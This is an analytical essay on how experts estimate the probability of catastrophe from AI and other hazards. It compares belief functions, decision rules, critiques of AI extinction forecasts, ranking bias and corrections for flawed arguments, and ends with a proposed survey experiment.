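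Dempster's rule gives a lower answer than either expert's estimate because it treats the experts as independent sources, both of which mostly point away from catastrophe. If the experts instead meant the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, their estimates would not conflict, and either rule would give a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. The table also shows the results if the remainder is evidence against catastrophe but the analyst considers both experts only 30% reliable.

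| Treatment of the experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Remainder is evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Remainder is evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Each 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Each 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The differences grow with the number of experts. If ten experts all say 20% and count the other 80% as evidence against, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of about one in a million. If they count the other 80% as ignorance, the rule gives 89%. Both results assume that the ten experts have independent evidence. This is rarely true of AI, because most experts have read the same arguments. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests a form of averaging called logarithmic pooling. For the two experts with 30% reliability, this gives a Belief of 0.052, between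 their individual values of 0.045 and 0.06.

Lohn concedes that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. A standard paradox, adapted here to AI, illustrates the problem. One expert assigns 99% to AI doing no serious harm and 1% to a moderate disaster. Another assigns 99% to extinction and 1% to a moderate disaster. The moderate disaster is the only outcome both consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes it certain, although both thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule assigns almost all the weight to ignorance, which seems much closer to what a reader should conclude from the two forecasts.

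The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a more basic objection. Lohn quotes him as agreeing that Belief and Plausibility offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But in the same 1990 paper, Pearl argued that the methods for updating and combining these numbers can violate ordinary patterns of sound reasoning and that the results are a poor basis for decisions. In his view, Belief measures the chance that the evidence proves a claim, not the chance that the claim is true. Someone betting on the die needs to know the chance of a star, but the evidence guarantees only that it is at least 1/6.

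Lohn notes that an expert who can't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe may be no better at estimating the strength of the evidence for one, and that analysts have much more practice with probabilities. But people may find it easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert is right. Lohn cares more about clear communication than accuracy. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Those two questions seem worth adding to any survey, whatever one thinks of Dempster's rule.

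### What a decision-maker can do with each form

Suppose officials can do nothing, adopt the moderate safety measure described earlier, or adopt a strict one. The moderate measure costs 15 units. The strict one costs 60 and cuts the probability of catastrophe by 90%. The table shows the sum of each option's cost and the expected harm that remains. The first probability is the skeptics' and the last is the concerned group's. The two in between are the geometric mean of the groups' odds and the arithmetic mean of their probabilities.

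| Option | 0.1% | 1.8% | 12.6% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 18 | 126 | 250 |
| Moderate measure | 15 | 22 | 65 | 115 |
| Strict measure | 60 | 62 | 73 | 85 |

Officials with a single probability can choose the option with the lowest expected loss. But here that option depends on how they combine the groups' estimates. It is to do nothing if they pool the groups' odds geometrically, and to buy the moderate measure if they take the arithmetic mean.

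The value they place on the loss can matter even more. If they count the lives of all future generations and put the loss at a million units instead of a thousand, the strict measure is best even at the skeptics' 0.1%. RAND describes philosophers who reason this way and others who put more weight on people already suffering harm, and it designed its framework for both to use. Deep uncertainty includes such disagreements about values, which more evidence about AI would not settle.

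Expected value can also be used to estimate the value of better evidence. Barrett applies a standard tool, the expected value of perfect information, to research on catastrophic risks. Suppose officials think the skeptics and the concerned group are equally likely to be right. If they acted now, they would choose the moderate measure, with an expected loss of about 65. If they could first find out which group was right, they would do nothing if it was the skeptics and choose the strict measure if it was the concerned group, for an average loss of 43. Finding out is therefore worth about 22 units to them. But this calculation requires a probability that each group is right, so someone who will only state a range can't use it.

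Someone with only a range can prepare for its worst end. At 25%, the strict measure has the lowest loss, so a cautious official would choose it. But this rule ignores everything except the highest probability the analyst was unwilling to exclude. If officials used Plausibility in the same way, they would adopt strict measures against every danger that nobody had good evidence to rule out. Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures for AI may lead to more aggressive policy. Officials who know little about the risk would then lean towards strong action on AI, whereas under RAND's approach they would lean towards doing research first.

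A less extreme rule minimises the largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between the loss from the chosen option and the loss from the best one. The largest regret is 165 units for doing nothing, 59 for the strict measure and 30 for the moderate measure, so this rule favours the moderate measure. Another rule takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst cases. The moderate measure has the lowest average as long as the worst case gets between about 10% and 60% of the weight, so officials who disagree about how cautious to be could still agree on it.

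This is a robust choice, meaning that it does reasonably well across the range without being the best at every point. Analysts who look for robust choices also ask when a plan would fail. The moderate measure stops being the best option if the risk is above 15%, so officials could adopt it now and agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger the strict one. RAND favours testing and revising plans in this way. Officials would need to define the warning signs carefully, though. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed such a threshold, which suggests that it could be hard to tell whether one has been reached, even with extensive access to private data.

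Farber's advice to US regulators is similar. He accepts ordinary cost-benefit analysis when agencies can estimate probabilities with reasonable confidence, but warns that leaving out a possible catastrophe because its probability is unknown could badly distort the analysis, since this amounts to counting the harm as zero. In its 2003 guidance, the federal government told agencies to describe such harms through scenarios but gave little help in building them. Farber wants agencies to build the scenarios systematically and use formal methods to compare policies across them. For AI, an agency could publish a table like the one above and state which decision rule it used, so that critics could dispute the rule as well as the probabilities.

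## Knowledge or method: the arguments

Critics could object to the probabilities in such a table on two grounds. They could say that nobody knows enough about AI to give a probability, or that people know just as little about several other risks and the figures for AI stand out because of who gave them and how. Either claim might explain the gap between AI and the other risks, but the first calls for more evidence and the second for better questions.

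### The case that nobody knows enough

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, blame a lack of knowledge. They have no objection in principle to giving one-off events a probability, a practice that Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends for AI among other things. Their objection is to governments acting on the result. The argument has four steps:

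- A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could not simply reject.
- A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, with a reliable theory, or with a record of accurate forecasts.
- Forecasts of extinction through AI have none of these.
- Governments should therefore not base policy on them.

The usual reply to the opening step is that governments cannot avoid choosing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings before the launch. When doing nothing is one of the options, officials have to work with rough, disputed probabilities from experts. Aryeh Englander, commenting on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay, added that uncertainty means the risk could be high as well as low. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies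 that would help even if the risk were negligible, and Englander asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk were high. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. That may be a fair rule for politics, but it gives no reason to think the risk is low. They also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast without a reference class.

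Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a spectrum by how well past cases help to estimate their probability. A coin toss is at the easy end. Estimates for car accidents might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough for an insurer. Political upheavals are harder to estimate, and extinction through AI is at the far end. People have compared it with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

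This test would also rule out most estimates of the risks from nuclear escalation and engineered pandemics, which lack a reference class too, and few people would want governments to ignore both. Hickman (2024) gives the nuclear example in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. James Acton, writing for the forecasting site Metaculus, compared forecasting nuclear escalation to predicting the 2024 US election using only results from before 1804. Baum and his colleagues have compiled 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, from an alleged threat by President Truman in 1946 to the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018, but scholars disagree about how close they came. For engineered pandemics, there is no past global catastrophe to count.

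Still, nuclear weapons exist, and everyone agrees on roughly what they would do. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* makes the argument about knowledge more precise by asking whether new evidence can force people to agree. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | catastrophe is coming) / P(evidence | it is not)

Each new observation of an asteroid fits some orbits much better than others, so people who started with very different estimates of the risk come to agree. Another year of AI progress without a disaster is about as likely whether or not AI eventually causes a catastrophe, so it barely changes anyone's estimate. To move from 0.1% to the concerned group's 25%, the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study would have to see evidence about 330 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

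A reader objected that there is plenty of relevant evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, and that an ideal reasoner could use it to settle the matter. The author replied that the amount of evidence is irrelevant if all of it is equally likely under both stories. That is too strong as a general claim, since the skeptics did name a finding that would shift their views, but no short-run question in that study was expected to close much of the gap. The likelihood ratio between the two stories isn't exactly 1, but it may be close enough for the author's point to hold over the next few years.

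Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroids as the exception, a risk that researchers can estimate with the help of theory. Researchers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, and can use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would cause global famine. This account overstates how well asteroids are understood, because the size that would cause extinction is uncertain. Still, theory helps more with asteroids than with AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people would lose control of such AI.

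### Track records and hidden forecasts

The remaining way to justify a probability is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports less than 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score, an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier rule. These totals are so large partly because the two forecast different events, which makes luck affect their scores far more than skill does. If they forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. Nobody has a record that long, so an evaluator still could not reliably tell which forecaster is better.

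Their claim that scoring pushes estimates upwards is weaker. Because the logarithmic rule penalises a mistaken 0% so heavily, they think an unsure forecaster scores best by reporting the high end of a range. But someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. That is near the high end, but it is also the probability that follows from those beliefs.

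Hickman, who worked at Metaculus when writing the reply, argues that people who refuse to give a number are still making a forecast, but one that is harder to examine. Anyone who calls a risk "negligible" has made a forecast, and readers will disagree about what the word means. Numbers also let readers see where two people differ. In Hickman's example, a skeptic puts extinction through AI at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. The skeptic sees a 1% chance of a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the US power grid for a day, and the worried person sees an 80% chance. If the attack happened, the skeptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand, and the worried person only to 10.2%.

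The skeptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction if it happens give a combined risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times the skeptic's original estimate for all routes to extinction combined. Hickman doesn't mention this, but it supports using numbers, because nobody could have detected the inconsistency if the skeptic had only said "very unlikely".

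Hickman also gives a case where forecasting did well on an unusual event. In December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. Their estimate rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. The example shows that forecasts can be useful without a clear reference class. But these forecasters could see troops gathering at the border and had an answer within weeks, while forecasters of extinction by 2100 have no comparably visible sign to go on and won't get an answer that soon.

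Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no AI extinction estimate is trustworthy enough to justify a drastic policy on its own, but that doesn't mean officials should ignore the estimates. In the same essay, they accept forecasts of AI milestones and ask forecasters to explain their methods. Officials can at least learn what to watch for from an estimate that comes with reasons.

### The case that method makes the gap

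The rival explanation is that the estimates differ because different people gave them, in different answer formats, and because some cover the whole path to extinction while others cover only the first event. If these differences are large enough, they could produce a gap between the estimates for two risks even if the risks were equally dangerous and equally well understood.

One reply is that the gap remains when the method stays the same. The tournament's superforecasters, for example, gave answers for AI and natural causes that differed 90-fold. However, the gap could come from who was on the panel. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pathogens* objects that the tournament's biology experts included graduate students whom the organisers chose because they already worried about existential risk.

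This objection is stronger against the experts than against the superforecasters. Even if the 9% of superforecasters who had attended an effective altruism meetup all gave the highest estimates in the group, removing them would lower the median to what had been about the 45th percentile, which is unlikely to close a 90-fold gap. The earlier estimates that everyone had read could still have affected the forecasts.

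Ranking risks is a less obvious way that method can affect results. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies the "optimizer's curse": when someone ranks uncertain estimates and picks the highest, it is probably one that errors pushed up. Poorly understood risks have larger errors, so they are more likely to come first.

To see how large the effect could be, the blogger simulated an analyst who ranks 100 threats and whose estimates are typically wrong by a factor of up to 100 in either direction. In the median run, the analyst overestimated the top threat by a factor of about 60,000. In another version, half the threats were "grounded", with typical errors of up to tenfold, and half were "speculative", with errors of up to a hundredfold. The top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, although the grounded one was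 actually four times as dangerous.

The 60,000 figure comes mostly from the simulation's assumption that the true risks follow a power law, in which 90% of threats have a probability between one in ten million and one in a million. The chance that any of the 100 threats exceeds 1% is about 0.1%, so an analyst in that world who estimates a risk at 1% is almost certainly wrong, whatever effect the ranking has. A commenter similarly objected that the true risks were too close together and the errors too large. titotal replied with a run that used more varied risks and smaller errors, and the overestimate was still more than 100-fold.

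The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. An analyst who compares AI with asteroids should expect more error in the AI estimate, and so should lower that estimate somewhat. The size of the reduction depends on how common serious threats are, which nobody knows. The correction is also weaker if people came to worry about AI because of particular arguments and not because it ranked highest on a list of risks.

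Estimates of a new risk can fall even if they were right at first. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* credits Toby Ord with observing that a low but well-calibrated estimate should usually decline as evidence arrives, because most such dangers never happen. The post infers that people mostly overestimate newly identified risks, but this doesn't follow. If ten unrelated dangers each have a 10% probability, about nine estimates should fall to zero and one should rise to 100%, even though the original figures were right. Similarly, the estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth fell to zero, but the earlier estimate wasn't a mistake.

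### When a small probability is too small

The gap could also be misleading from the other side, if the figures for natural hazards are too low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientific report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

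P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in the report is one in a thousand, and the risk if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

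The chance that the report's argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all journals got as much scrutiny as the best ones. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a yield of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

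The main example is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk from strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each would mean a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, more than a million times the stated risk. The analysis did fail to allow for the fact that observers will always find their own planet intact, and the collider ran for five years before anyone corrected this. The correction lowered the estimate to below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed matters as much as the chance that it is flawed.

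That risk is also the hardest to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor note that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, or the danger if it is. Ord and colleagues accept that estimates of both will be crude, but argue that they are enough to show when a very small figure is untrustworthy. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

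The correction matters only when the original estimate is very low and the stakes are very high. It might raise an estimate of 0.001% to 0.002%, but it would raise one of 10% only to about 10.001%. It also doesn't rule out every action with an imaginable danger. Dropping a pencil has no plausible way of ending the world, so it seems no riskier than not dropping it. The correction is smaller when several independent arguments support the estimate. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Arguments that rely on the same physics are not fully independent, so the chance that they all fail is higher.

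For natural hazards, humanity's survival is one such independent argument. Take the long-run risk from 10 km asteroids, about one in a million per century. If astronomers had made some serious error, the true risk could be higher, but the survival record makes a rate above 0.11% per century doubtful. Using that as a rough ceiling, a one-in-a-thousand chance of error gives

10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³ × 0.0011 ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁶

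The asteroid estimate roughly doubles, which reduces the ratio of the superforecasters' AI risk estimate to the asteroid risk from nearly 4,000 to about 1,800. Even with a 1% chance of argument error, the AI estimate would still be about 300 times as high. Argument error therefore cannot eliminate the difference in extinction risk. It could matter more for the collapse of civilization, because the survival record provides little evidence about that risk.

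Nothing comparable limits the correction for AI. Suppose someone argues that the chance of extinction through AI is one in a million. If the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is 5%, the total risk is about 0.05%, or 500 times the original figure. This is the best reason to distrust extremely low estimates for AI. Ignorance alone can also push an estimate up in this way, since people who know little about a danger cannot be confident enough to put it at one in a million.

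### Thorstad's doubts about high estimates

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that authors who give high estimates of risk have justified them. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) examines the estimates in Ord's book *The Precipice* of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics within a century, and a 1 in 10,000 chance from natural ones.

Ord used the fossil record to argue that natural pandemics are unlikely to cause extinction. Most of the remaining risk would then come from a collapse of civilization with no recovery, and Thorstad finds no argument for putting that risk at 1 in 10,000. For engineered pandemics, Ord described laboratory leaks, the Soviet weapons programme, cheaper biotechnology and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in Japan. Thorstad accepts most of these facts but does not see how they support an estimate of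 1 in 30. A US government report on research that makes pathogens more dangerous modelled at most 80 million deaths, far short of extinction.

Replying to Thorstad in the comments, Steven Byrnes wrote that biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it is now, and that there cannot yet be direct evidence of this. Other readers challenged the claim that most experts are deeply skeptical of Ord's figure. One had found only seven authors and a panel of four supporting that claim, and another noted that the tournament's biology experts had raised their median estimate for extinction to 1%. Those biology experts were few and partly chosen for their concern, so neither side has a sample that shows what biologists think.

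The lack of an argument for Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 does not justify an estimate of 1 in 30,000. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord as saying that his numbers are meant only to show the right order of magnitude. But the superforecasters' median for extinction through engineered pathogens was 0.01%, more than 300 times lower than Ord's 1 in 30, so even the order of magnitude is in dispute. Thorstad's criticism is strongest if read as a demand for a step-by-step argument, such as the one Carlsmith wrote for AI.

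In an earlier paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that high estimates, if right, tend to weaken the case for reducing existential risk. If every century has a 20% risk, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If every century has a 1% risk, removing this century's raises the expectation from 99 to 100, so the gain is one century either way. High estimates support an enormous value for prevention only if the danger is temporary, which an estimate for this century alone cannot show. For example, if the risk is 20% now and 0.1% in every later century, removing the present risk adds about 200 expected centuries.

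### What each explanation predicts

The explanations based on knowledge and method make different predictions about the same panel.

| Observation | If lack of knowledge explains the gap | If method explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers in one format | Much wider for AI than for hazards with a record | Similar for all hazards |
| Switch from percentages to "1 in X" | Large change for AI, small change where people have seen a record | Similar change for all hazards |
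| New evidence | Answers converge if it is a record, but not if it is only arguments | Answers change less than they do with a new format or panel |
| Panel chosen at random | Gap remains | Gap shrinks |

Existing results fit both explanations. The tournament's two groups agreed about natural causes other than disease but not about AI, as one would expect if a record of past events produces agreement. When members of the public answered in a different format, their estimates for AI and for all causes fell by similar factors, which looks more like an effect of method. But neither of those risks has such a record, so the comparison cannot show whether one would have kept the answers stable.

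A better experiment would vary the evidence and the format separately. The organisers would choose a rare hazard whose frequency they know but participants don't, such as the failure of a certain type of dam. Half the participants would see a table of past failures. The other half would see only essays by engineers who disagree about how such dams might fail, which is roughly the evidence people have about AI. Within each half, the organisers would randomly assign people to answer in percentages or as "1 in X". Each participant would then estimate the risks from AI and asteroids in the same format.

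If lack of knowledge causes the high and scattered answers, people who read only the essays should give higher and more varied estimates than people who saw the table, whichever format they use. If method causes them, the format should matter more than the reading. The format might also have a large effect only on people who read the essays. That would mean that people who know little could give almost any answer, and that the format determines which one they give. The 600,000-fold change in the public's AI estimates makes this last outcome the most likely.

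If individual answers typically vary by a factor of 100 in either direction, the experiment would need only about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a threefold effect of evidence or format. Testing whether one effect depends on the other would take about 2,000 people.

To test the effect of recruitment as well, the organisers could draw names at random from professional societies, pay enough that most people accept, and ask each person beforehand whether they would have taken part for nothing. If those who would have volunteered gave much higher estimates for AI than the rest, recruitment would explain part of the gap. Because the true frequency of dam failures is known, the organisers could also see which evidence and format brought people closest to it. They could not check this for AI, and a method that works for dams might still fail there.
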